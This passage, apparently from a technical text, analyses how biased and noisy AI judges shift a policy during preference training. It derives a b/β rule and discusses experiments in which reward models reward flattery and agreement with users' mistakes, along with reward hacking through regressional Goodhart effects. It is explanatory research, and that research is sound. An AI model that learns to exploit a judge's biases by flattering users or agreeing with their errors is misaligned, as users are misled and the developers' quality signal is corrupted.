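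Suppose that the running example's judge scores 500 labelled responses once each and the gaps have a variance of 1.13. The bias accounts for 0.3² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.008 of this. Fresh noise, measured by repeated scoring, has a standard deviation of 0.6 and accounts for 0.36. Each label is the average of two raters whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, which accounts for 0.125. The remaining 0.64, with a sampling error of about 0.07, is the variance of the persistent error, so that error has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A developer who treated the labels as perfect would estimate it at 0.87 points.

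Sunkavalli's audit compared these parts in twelve models, which each scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges differed most in severity, with the average scores of the harshest and most lenient 219 points apart. A constant offset like this cancels in training, but the other differences don't. Noise that changed each time a judge rescored an essay had a standard deviation of 43 points, and judges' lasting disagreements about particular essays had a standard deviation of 59 points. The lasting part includes both persistent error and any directional biases that differ between judges. Averaging many scores from one judge would remove only the 43-point part. Neither figure includes errors that all twelve judges shared, so the lasting part is probably larger.

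A judge may also compress its scores into a narrower range than people use. The gap between judge and human scores then changes with quality, so a constant correction is not enough. Fitting a straight line corrects for this, but noise in the human labels can create the same pattern. Unusually low labels are partly low by chance, so an accurate judge would score those essays higher. Sunkavalli checked for this on four sets of English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and measuring the gap between the judge's scores and another rater's. The compression was real on two sets, absent on one and reversed on the fourth. On the Portuguese essays, correcting each judge's offset with 100 human-scored examples reduced its typical error from 191 to 160 points, and fitting a line reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained, though some of it comes from the human scores.

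Existing datasets often contain labels for another model's responses. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each labelled pair by the probability of its responses under the policy being trained, divided by their probability under the model that wrote them. These ratios can be enormous for long responses, so a few pairs can dominate the estimate. Collecting new labels for the policy's own responses avoids this problem.

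Human raters can also share a bias, and what it favors can then be mistaken for quality in their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have not yet tested this, but they argue that collecting more labels might not remove such a shift.

Persistent error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so it includes biases towards traits the developer never thought to test. A simple way to check for these biases is to read the responses that the judge overscored most. If many of them share a trait, such as invented citations, the developer can build matched pairs to test for it and count the result as directional bias.

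### Two judges with the same accuracy

Developers usually choose judges by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better response. Accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from directional ones. Suppose two judges score responses whose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The first judge has only random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has no random error but adds 1.17 points to any response with a certain trait, which half of all responses have regardless of their quality.

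For the judge with random error, accuracy depends only on the ratio of error to quality:

accuracy = 1 − arctan(0.5/1)/π = 1 − 0.148 = 85.2%.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the same quantity as an integral and solve it numerically.

The biased judge makes no mistakes on the half of pairs where both responses have the trait or neither does. On the other half, it picks the wrong response when the one without the trait is better by less than 1.17 points. The quality difference between two random responses has a standard deviation of √2, so this happens with probability Φ(1.17/√2) − 0.5 = 0.296, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The judge's accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.296 = 85.2%.

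At β = 0.25, training on the judge with random error leaves the trait at 50%, because the error gives responses with and without the trait the same average weight. Training on the biased judge multiplies the weight of every response with the trait by exp(1.17/0.25) = 108. This raises the odds of the trait from 1:1 to 108:1, a frequency of 99%.

Breaking accuracy down by trait reveals the difference:

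| Pairs | Judge with random error | Judge with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses have the trait, or neither | 85% | 100% |
| Only the better response has it | 85% | 100% |
| Only the worse response has it | 85% | 41% |
| All pairs | 85% | 85% |

Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well the resulting policy performs. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a model's rewards correlated strongly with how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone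 might not.

### Biases measured in recent judges

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on their edited pairs. They counted how often a judge that had chosen correctly before the edit chose wrongly after it. The last column averages the results across all the traits and cues that apply to each judge, up to twelve.

| Judge | Length | Flattery or agreement | Attractive formatting | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
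| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11% | 8% | 22% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51% | 45% | 53% | 42% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 14% | 20% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38% | 20% | 35% | 23% |

General-purpose models mostly did better than models specially trained to write judgments, such as Prometheus. The last model in the table did well on the original pairs, so its accuracy there didn't reveal its biases. These percentages probably overstate bias in the judges that generate text, because fresh noise also reverses correct verdicts and the test didn't re-run the unedited pairs to measure this. The two models at the bottom are reward models, which give a response the same score every time, so fresh noise can't explain their reversals.

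A preference for length appears in most tests, but its size varies with the judge and the method. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and had twelve judges compare the same pairs in both orders. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than people did. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge also favored that family's responses. The researchers didn't edit the responses, so longer ones may also have differed in other ways that judges and people value differently. Reber and colleagues found that such differences matter. For several leading reward models of 2024, double rewrites gave a much smaller effect of length than simple averages did.

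Bharadwaj and colleagues edited the responses and found that reward models preferred the longer version only 60% of the time. The problems were larger with vague answers and technical jargon, where reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Irrelevant cues can still bias newer models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that labels stating who wrote a response can bias judges in either direction. A developer can leave these labels out, but flattery and length are part of the response itself.

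Most of these studies publish percentages, which are not enough to predict how a trained policy will behave. A judge that prefers the flattering version of equally good responses 80% of the time could have a bias of 1.2 points with random error of 1 point, or a bias of 0.3 points with random error of 0.25 points. At β = 0.25, the larger bias multiplies the odds of flattery by about 120 and the smaller one by 3.3.

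## Calculating how far a directional bias moves the policy

A judge that overscores a trait by b points adds b/β to the trait's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the trait's frequency. A developer who has measured b can therefore use β and the trait's present frequency to predict how common the trait will become. The rule assumes that responses with and without the trait have the same distribution of quality.

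### The b/β rule

As before, m₁ is the average weight, exp(score/β), of responses with the trait, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The first group's share of the new policy is proportional to p·m₁ and the second group's to (1 − p)·m₀, so

new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀.

If quality has the same distribution in both groups, the scores of responses with the trait have the same distribution as the other scores, moved up by b. Moving every score up by b multiplies every weight by exp(b/β). So m₁ = exp(b/β)·m₀, and

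new log-odds = old log-odds + b/β.

The quality distribution is the same in both groups, so its shape cancels out. The judge's persistent error also cancels out if its distribution is the same in both groups.

In the running example, b is 0.3 and flattery starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattery | KL from flattery | KL from quality, bell curve | KL from quality, capped at 3 points |
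|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 13% | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 27% | 0.11 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 69% | 1.0 | 50 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 98% | 2.1 | 200 | 7.1 |

The policy's total KL divergence is the sum of the divergence due to flattery and the divergence due to quality, because the two are independent in the reference policy and contribute separate factors to the weight. Persistent error would add more, which the table leaves out. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the tilt raises its average by 1/β points and leaves its spread unchanged, which contributes 1/(2β²) nats to the divergence.

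The bell curve becomes implausible well before the bottom of the table. At β = 0.1 it puts the average response 10 points above the old average, and the reference policy would produce a response that good less than once in 10²³ attempts. Real quality and the judge's scale both have upper limits, so the last column assumes that no response is more than 3 points above the old average. Total KL then levels off at around 7 nats, but the flattery column stays the same, so the prediction for flattery is more reliable than the prediction for total KL.

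The rule can fail even when flattering and plain responses have the same average quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1.1 points for flattering responses and 1 point for plain ones. This difference adds 0.105/β² to the log-odds of flattery. At β = 0.25, it adds 1.7, more than the 1.2 from the bias. Together, the two effects raise flattery to 66%, compared with 27% from the bias alone.

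The rule also depends on the direction of the KL penalty. A penalty in the opposite direction, which GRPO's resembles, doesn't give exponential weights. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that each response's weight is instead inversely proportional to how far its score lies below a constant Λ, which is higher than every score. The same bias therefore matters most among the highest-scoring responses. An extra 0.3 points raises a response's probability by only 11% if its score was 3 points below Λ, but quadruples it if the score was 0.4 points below.

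### How the shift builds up during training

Training reaches the shift through many small updates. Write z for the current log-odds of flattery and z₀ for the starting value, and consider only changes in how often the policy flatters. Raising p by a small amount raises the average score by b times that amount. It also raises the KL divergence by z − z₀ times that amount. The objective therefore has a slope of b − β(z − z₀) with respect to p. Since p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as z changes, a gradient update moves z by an amount proportional to

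p(1 − p) · [b − β(z − z₀)].

In the running example with β = 0.1, the bracket starts at 0.3. It shrinks to 0.18 when flattery reaches 27%, to 0.08 at 50%, and to zero at 69%. Until then, every update has the same sign on average, so even very small updates add up. If a run overshoots, the bracket turns negative and the penalty pulls flattery back down. Random errors with the same distribution in both groups add no term to the bracket.

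Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find a restoring term of the same form for GRPO training with a checker that sometimes marks answers wrongly. They show that for any positive β, the share of bad answers has exactly one stable resting point strictly between 0 and 1. It differs from b/β because their reward term has an extra factor of p(1 − p) and, as GRPO requires, is divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

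Without a penalty, the bracket stays at b and the log-odds keep growing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case for a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each outcome. They prove that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an outcome's score minus the policy's current average score. With only a flattering and a plain outcome, this equals 2p(1 − p)b, which has the same form as the update above without the penalty.

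With more outcomes, a common one has an initial advantage because each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example with three responses, the average score is 0.63. The good plain response has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 1, so its update is 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.185. The flattering response has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 1.3, so its update is 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.067. The flattering response therefore at first becomes less likely relative to the good plain one, even though it scores higher.

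Here the good plain response gets the largest initial update but the flattering response eventually wins, contrary to Sinha and colleagues' inference that the outcome with the largest initial update wins. In a step-by-step calculation with their equation, the good plain response gains until the weak plain one has fallen from 40% to about 7%. By then the policy's average score is close to 1, so the good plain response no longer scores much above average, and the flattering response begins to gain on it. Flattery stays near 10% throughout this first phase, so a developer who stopped the run there would conclude that the bias was harmless, though further training would take flattery towards 100%.

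### What limits the shift

A rare trait can absorb a large shift in log-odds and still be rare. Its frequency passes 50% only when β falls below

b / ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀],

where p₀ is its starting frequency. With a bias of 0.3, that threshold is 0.137 for a trait that starts at 10%, 0.065 for one at 1% and 0.043 for one at 0.1%. Making the trait a hundred times rarer lowers the threshold by a factor of only about three.

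GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equivalent condition for two groups of responses in a small simulation. One group had a reward of 0.75 and the other 1.0, but the reference policy made responses in the lower-reward group about 6.7 times as likely. They calculated that the policy would switch from favouring one group to the other at β = 0.13. In the simulation, the policy favoured the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

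Rarity has a stronger effect on speed, because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a rare trait, so its log-odds barely move at first. With plain gradient updates and no penalty, a trait that starts at 1% takes about 8 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. Sampling is also a practical obstacle, because at 0.1% fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight contains the trait. Rad and colleagues note that this kind of training cannot create an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero, because it only reweights what the policy already produces.

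If the trait also lowers every response's quality by c points, that loss offsets the bias, and the shift in log-odds becomes (b − c)/β. At β = 0.1, flattery that lowers quality by 0.2 points rises from 10% to 23%, instead of the 69% it would reach with no loss of quality. With a loss of 0.3 points it stays at 10%, and with a loss of 0.5 points it falls to 1.5%. Lowering the penalty β magnifies the shift in either direction, so it helps if the trait lowers the judge's score on balance and hurts if the trait raises it.

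The shift also depends on how the trait is spread over prompts. A policy that flatters 10% of the time might do so with probability 10% on every prompt, or always flatter on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. In the second case, no bias changes its behaviour, because it gives only one kind of response on each prompt and has no alternative to reweight. Real policies fall in between. Suppose flattery starts at 0.1% on half the prompts and 19.9% on the other half. At β = 0.1, it rises to 2% on the first half and 83% on the second, an average of 43%. Applying the rule to the overall rate of 10% gives 69%.

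If the bias is positive and the same on every prompt, applying the rule to the trait's overall rate can overstate the rise but not understate it. The developer should therefore estimate the trait's frequency for each prompt, or at least for each group of similar prompts, apply the rule to each, and average the results.

### When the penalty is close to zero

Many recipes for training on automatically checked reasoning problems have no KL penalty, according to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

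Training changes the log-ratio of a flattering response's probability to a plain response's by (b − gap)/β, where b is the judge's bias toward flattery and the gap is how much better the plain response really is. If the two are equally good, the change comes entirely from the bias. With a bias of 0.3, the flattering response takes all the probability as β approaches zero, even if the plain response is 0.2 points better. If the plain response is 0.4 points better, it takes all the probability instead, because the gap exceeds the bias.

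When β is near zero, even a small difference in reward can greatly change the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative probability by more than 10⁴³. A bias of only 0.005 points multiplies it by 148. Detecting a bias that small would take about 627,000 matched pairs, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section. At such settings, a developer can't rule out a harmful bias by measuring the judge, unless the trait also clearly lowers quality.

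A real network may be unable to reproduce the tilted optimum, leaving training to select among simpler policies. Dymetman shows that when β is small enough, any advantage in average reward outweighs any difference in distance from the reference policy. Suppose a network could only always flatter or never flatter. Always flattering scores 0.3 points more and has a divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 0.11 for never flattering. Always flattering becomes the better policy when β falls below 0.3/2.20 = 0.137, the same value at which flattery passes 50% under the tilted optimum. At that point flattery would jump from 0% to 100% instead of rising gradually as it does in the table.

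The rule can also predict too much flattery when β is tiny. It assumes that flattering and plain responses have the same distribution of quality all the way to the top, because only the very best responses matter when β is that small. That is reasonable for an open question with many equally good answers, some flattering and some plain, but it fails if a prompt has one best answer. Suppose the reference policy can give 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, 100 of them flattering, and each response's quality is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The highest-quality response is flattering on 10% of such prompts. With the bias of 0.3, the highest-scoring response is flattering on 22%. As β approaches zero, the average share of flattering responses across these prompts approaches 22%, while the b/β rule predicts 100%. The best plain response is usually more than 0.3 points better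 than the best flattering one because there are nine times as many plain responses.

Training may also remove variety that the tilted optimum would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format, and anything else earned 0. The tilted optimum keeps the two answers in their original ratio for every value of β. But across several seeds and values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single answer, mostly to 1, which the starting model already produced more often. One possible explanation, based on the equation from Sinha and colleagues, is that the more common of two equally rewarded answers gets larger updates while the policy is still making mistakes.

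If a trait such as flattery is already common among good responses, training may make it more common even with a perfectly fair judge. To attribute a rise in flattery to the judge's bias, a developer needs a comparison run with the bias removed and the same starting model, β and number of steps.

### How much of a rise the bias explains

Some traits become more common because they improve responses. Suppose that worked examples raise the quality of a response by 0.2 points on average, with no change in spread, and that the judge overscores them by another 0.3. They start in 10% of responses, and β is 0.25. Training with an accurate judge would add 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 to their log-odds and raise their share to 20%. Training with the biased judge adds a further 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and raises their share to 45%.

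The number of percentage points attributed to the bias depends on the order of the calculation. Adding the bias after the quality difference raises the frequency from 20% to 45%, or 25 points, but adding it first raises the frequency from 10% to 27%, or 17 points. In log-odds, the bias adds b/β, here 1.2, in either order. So a developer who observes a frequency of 45% after training can subtract b/β from its log-odds and convert back, which gives the 20% that an accurate judge would have produced. This assumes that the run has come close to the tilted optimum. If it stopped early, b/β overstates the bias's contribution so far.

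The developer can make the same comparison before training, without assuming that the quality distributions have the same shape. Sampling responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(score/β) predicts how often the trait will appear after training. Subtracting b from the scores of responses with the trait and recalculating gives the frequency without the bias. The difference between the two frequencies is the change due to the bias. At small β, a few responses carry almost all the weight, so the estimate needs far more samples. A correction that holds the trait at its original frequency, like the one Shapira and colleagues derive, also removes the increase that quality justifies.

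An accurate judge would make agreement with a user's false belief rarer, because a response that corrects the user is better than one that confirms the mistake. If agreement becomes at all more common under the tilted optimum, the judge must be rewarding agreement more than it penalises the error.

### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with users' mistakes, and whether this predicts how selection changes a policy. They used questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark built partly from 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. They pressured the model either by having the user suggest an answer by saying "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or by having the user respond to the model's answer by saying it seems wrong and asking whether the model is sure.

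For each prompt, they generated 128 responses with instruction-tuned language models. They used a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the model to support the user's view in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, based on DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B.

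The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

This reward gap corresponds to b − c, the bias minus the quality loss, not to b alone. Since agreement was wrong on these prompts, a positive gap means the preference for agreement outweighed any reward for accuracy. A negative gap doesn't show that the reward model was unbiased, because its preference for agreement may have been too small to outweigh the error.

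To test the effect of selection, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap. For each prompt, they drew new responses from a different model, a supervised Llama 3 model from the RLHFlow project, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of draws increased, the selected responses agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The sign of the gap, measured on responses written under instructions, therefore predicted whether selection would increase or decrease agreement in another model's own responses.

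A public version of the supervised model that had been trained further with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the increase could have come from something in the training other than the reward gaps measured with the three reward models.

Shapira and colleagues note that their two system prompts may have changed the tone of the responses as well as the content, for example by making the agreeing responses more encouraging or less hedged. They didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may be a preference for style. The matched pairs described in the previous section would help separate that from a preference for agreement. This problem affects the best-of-n result less, since those responses were generated without the special instructions, but that result tests only the direction of the change. Neither experiment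 tests whether the log-odds of agreement move by the predicted amount as β varies.

When the gap differs between prompts, applying the b/β rule to the average gap can predict a shift in the wrong direction. Suppose the gap is +0.3 on 35% of prompts and −0.3 on the rest, agreement starts at 10% everywhere, and β is 0.1. The average gap is −0.09, so the rule predicts that agreement will fall to 4%. Applying the rule to each group separately gives 69% on the first and 0.6% on the second, or 25% overall, so a judge that penalizes sycophancy on average can still make the policy much more sycophantic.

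## Calculating what random error does

A judge's random errors change which policy is optimal in training only if the judge repeats them, and even then they usually don't make any particular trait more common. Errors that vary each time the judge scores the same response only make training slower.

### Fresh noise and the optimum

Write ξ for the fresh noise, so that the judge gives response y a score of r(y) + ξ. By definition ξ averages zero for every response, so the policy's average score is

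Σ π(y) · E[r(y) + ξ] = Σ π(y) r(y).

The KL penalty doesn't depend on the score, so every policy has the same objective value with the noise as without it, and the same policy is best. This is true even if the noise is very large, or larger for some responses than for others.

The weight exp(score/β) should use a response's average score, because the noise enters after the policy has produced the response and differs each time the response appears. Using a single noisy score would wrongly predict that responses with erratic scores gain probability, since the exponential magnifies upward errors more than it shrinks downward ones. A developer who predicts a trait's frequency by weighting sampled responses should therefore score each response several times and average the scores before taking the exponential.

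What the noise does affect is the updates. Each update multiplies a response's score, minus a baseline, by the direction that makes the response more probable, and averages over the sampled responses. Because the score enters only as a multiplier, a bias shifts the average update, while zero-mean noise only makes updates vary more. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, build a convergence bound on this. They train agents that write machine-learning experiments, and a language model predicts each experiment's result instead of running it. After T updates of step size γ, the agent's average score falls short of the best possible by at most

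(1 − γμ/4)^T · Δ₀ + O(M²B²) + O(γV),

where Δ₀ is the initial shortfall, B is the largest bias, V is the variance of the updates including the noise, and μ and M are constants of the problem. The first term fades with training and the third shrinks with smaller steps. The second contains neither T nor γ, so no amount of training removes it. The bound is a worst case and has no KL penalty. Their "bias" is also broader than the directional bias b, since it includes any error that survives rescoring, and so persistent error too.

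### Adding up N judgements

Suppose the judge scores N flattering responses. The bias adds b each time, for a total of N·b. The noise partly cancels. Its variances add up to Nσ², where σ is its standard deviation for one score, so its total typically wanders by about σ√N. The two are equal when

N = (σ/b)².

With σ = 1, that is about 11 judgements for a bias of 0.3 and 10,000 for a bias of 0.01.

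| Judgements | Total from a bias of 0.3 | Total from a bias of 0.01 | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 100 |

At the crossing point, the noise still has about a 16% chance of outweighing the bias and reversing the direction of the net error. With four times as many judgements, that chance falls to about 2%.

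In practice the bias takes longer to overtake the noise, because differences in true quality also push flattery up or down at random. With the 1.5-point standard deviation found earlier for groups of eight with one flattering response, the bias matches the random error after (1.5/0.3)² ≈ 25 such groups. About 38% of groups have exactly one flattering response, so this takes about 66 prompts. A very small bias can remain smaller than the noise for a whole run. If a tenth of the 61,440 responses in the *MatrixReward* experiment flattered, a bias of 0.01 would add up to 61 points and the noise to about 78.

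The √N rule assumes independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average error never falls below a tenth of σ, however many judgements there are. Gupta and Joshi cite a much higher correlation, 0.53, between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. Correlation among responses to the same prompt does less harm than correlation across prompts, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any error that shifts all eight scores by the same amount.

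Noise can still give a response an update in the wrong direction. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies judges that weigh several stakeholders' interests in one score, examines how often GRPO gives the right sign to the update for a response one standard deviation from its group's mean. In the running example, if all the random error is fresh, the noise left after subtracting the mean of eight scores has a standard deviation of √(7/8) = 0.94. A response whose quality is 1 point above the group's mean then gets a positive update Φ(1/0.94) = 86% of the time. That is enough for the policy to learn if the other 14% are scattered at random. The paper's judges were noisiest where the stakeholders' interests diverged most, so learning would be slowest on the hardest trade-offs.

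With a KL penalty, the noise can't make the policy drift indefinitely, because the penalty keeps pulling it back. Take a toy policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of flattery, with updates of step size η averaged over B responses. Each update adds a variance of η²p(1 − p)σ²/B to the log-odds, and the penalty removes a fraction 2ηβp(1 − p) of the variance already there. When the two balance, the log-odds varies around the optimum with a standard deviation of

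σ √(η / (2βB)).

With σ = 1, η = 1, β = 0.1 and 512 responses per update, random judge error typically leaves the policy about 0.1 from its optimum. The bias of 0.3 moves the optimum by 3.

Developers can reduce the noise by averaging several scores or several criteria. *Learning to Present* (2026) trains a model to make slides, using a reward that combines several components, each with its own noise. It estimates that the total reward has a standard deviation of about 0.03, at most a tenth of that of any single component scored by a language model. Part of that reduction comes from small weights, which also shrink the signal. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the components share. The same system stores each judge score and reuses it when an identical output recurs, which saves calls to the judge but gives that output the same error every time instead of a fresh one.

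### Fresh noise under GRPO

The previous result doesn't hold for GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which noise increases. In the running example, fresh noise of 1 point raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.41. Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO's effective penalty coefficient is β times that standard deviation, so the noise acts like a 41% larger β. The policy therefore moves less towards both quality and flattery. Fresh noise also keeps the standard deviation from falling below σ, however similar the responses become, which limits how far the penalty can weaken.

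The division also enlarges noise when the responses in a group are equally good. If the judge's scores for eight such responses differ only by noise of 0.01 points, GRPO scales those differences up to the same size as the differences in any other group. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, but they are as large as the updates from a group with real differences in quality.

### Persistent error and the frequency of a trait

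Now let e(y) be an error that the judge repeats every time it scores response y. The policy can gain probability on responses with a lucky e, because the luck is still there next time. Write q for true quality and suppose that e is independent of both quality and flattery. The average weights of flattering and plain responses are then

m₁ = exp(b/β) · E[exp(q/β)] · E[exp(e/β)]

m₀ = E[exp(q/β)] · E[exp(e/β)].

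The odds of flattery change by the ratio m₁/m₀, so any factor that m₁ and m₀ share cancels. For a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1, that factor is exp(1/(2β²)), which is about 3,000 at β = 0.25, but flattery still ends at 27%, as it would with no random error. Quality and error don't have to be independent for this to hold, as long as their joint distribution is the same for flattering and plain responses.

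The cancellation relies on averages over many responses, but when β is close to zero, only the few highest-scoring responses matter. In the earlier example of a prompt with 1,000 equally likely responses, 100 of them flattering, the top-scoring response was flattering on 22% of such prompts with the bias and no random error. Adding persistent error with a standard deviation of 1 lowers that to about 18%, because the scores are more spread out and the 0.3-point bias has less effect on which response scores highest.

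### The cost of persistent error

Persistent error leaves flattery alone but wastes part of the policy's movement. With bell curves, the amount can be calculated exactly. Multiplying a bell curve of mean 0 and variance s² by exp(x/β) gives the exponent

−x²/(2s²) + x/β = −(x − s²/β)²/(2s²) + s²/(2β²).

The right-hand side describes a bell curve with the same variance and a mean of s²/β. Its KL divergence from the original is s²/(2β²). Quality has a variance of 1, so its average rises by 1/β. The error has a variance of σ², so its average rises by σ²/β, and the divergences add:

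KL = (1 + σ²) / (2β²).

| Case | β | Gain in true quality | Gain in judge score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Error of 1 point, same β | 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Error of 1 point, same KL | 0.354 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 8 |

At a fixed β, the policy gains as much true quality as it would with a perfect judge, but it moves twice as far from the reference policy, and the judge's scores exaggerate the gain by a factor of two. If the developer instead stops at a fixed number of nats D, the true gain is

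√(2D / (1 + σ²)),

or 2.83 points at 8 nats in place of 4.

This is the regressional Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues give its general formula for bell curves. If a response's score is x points above average, its true quality is on average

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points above average. With equal variances, half of any high score is luck. The formula also implies that true quality keeps rising, if more slowly, as the judge's score rises. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell. They concluded that regressional Goodhart couldn't be the only effect, unless the errors had some other distribution, and put the fall down mainly to the extremal kind.

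The wasted movement has a price in the objective itself. Measured by true quality minus the penalty, training on a perfect judge at β = 0.25 is worth 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 2 points. With the persistent error it is worth 4 − 0.25 × 16 = 0, so the developer does no better than by leaving the reference policy as it was. The loss is σ²/(2β). Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound of this form for errors of any shape. Converted from their inverse β, the loss is at most

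C · Var(error) / (2β).

The factor C accounts for the difference between the responses on which the developer measures the error and those the trained policy produces. It is the largest factor by which a response's probability under any policy on the path from the judge's optimum to the true optimum exceeds its probability in the measured set. If training makes some response 1,000 times as common as it was in the developer's sample, C is at least 1,000, and a small measured variance guarantees very little.

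By the same measure, the bias of 0.3 causes a loss of only about 0.03 points at β = 0.25. It moves the policy by 0.11 nats, while the persistent error moves it by 8 nats. So bias changes recognizable behaviour, such as how often the policy flatters, more than random error does, but it moves the policy a smaller total distance. The changes from persistent error differ from prompt to prompt, so a user wouldn't notice them as a habit.

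The real effect of random error is smaller than calculated, for two reasons. First, quality and errors both have limits. If neither can exceed its average by more than 3 points, quality rises by only 2.5 points at β = 0.25, and total KL still doubles, but from 3.7 to 7.5 nats instead of from 8 to 16. Second, and more importantly, a policy can exploit a persistent error only if it meets that error often enough. A long response almost never recurs word for word, so the policy meets an error specific to one text only as a single draw of noise. The policy can learn errors that many responses to a prompt share, such as a wrong date, if training returns to the prompt often. The tilted optimum is therefore a better guide for short answers and many passes over few prompts than for a single pass over many prompts.

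Averaging over different judges reduces persistent error, but the reduction is limited because judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent ones. Suppose the running example's error has a fresh variance of 0.36 and a persistent variance of 0.64, as in the measurement example. One judge then gives a true gain of 3.1 points at 8 nats. Nine independent judges would raise that to 3.9, but nine judges equivalent to two independent ones would raise it only to 3.5.

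### When errors vary more for one group

The cancellation fails if the judge's persistent errors are more variable for responses with the trait. Let the error variances be σ₁² with the trait and σ₀² without it. The two error factors are now exp(σ₁²/(2β²)) and exp(σ₀²/(2β²)), so the total change in log-odds is

b/β + (σ₁² − σ₀²)/(2β²).

The second term is positive if the judge makes larger errors in both directions when scoring flattering responses, even if it doesn't favor flattery on average. Perhaps praise sometimes causes it to miss a mistake and sometimes causes it to score too harshly. Selection then keeps the flattering responses that were scored too high and drops the rest.

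The second term has β² in the denominator, so it grows faster than the first as β falls. The two terms are equal at β = (σ₁² − σ₀²)/(2b). With variances of 1.1 and 1.0 and a bias of 0.3, this β is about 0.17.

| β | Log-odds from bias | Log-odds from variance | Flattery, bias only | Flattery, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 13% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.167 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 40% | 80% |
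| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 69% | 99.7% |

Without any bias, the difference in variance would raise flattery from 10% to 94% at β = 0.1. If flattering responses instead had the smaller variance, 0.9 against 1.0, flattery would become rarer than it was at the start for any β below 0.17, despite the bias in its favour.

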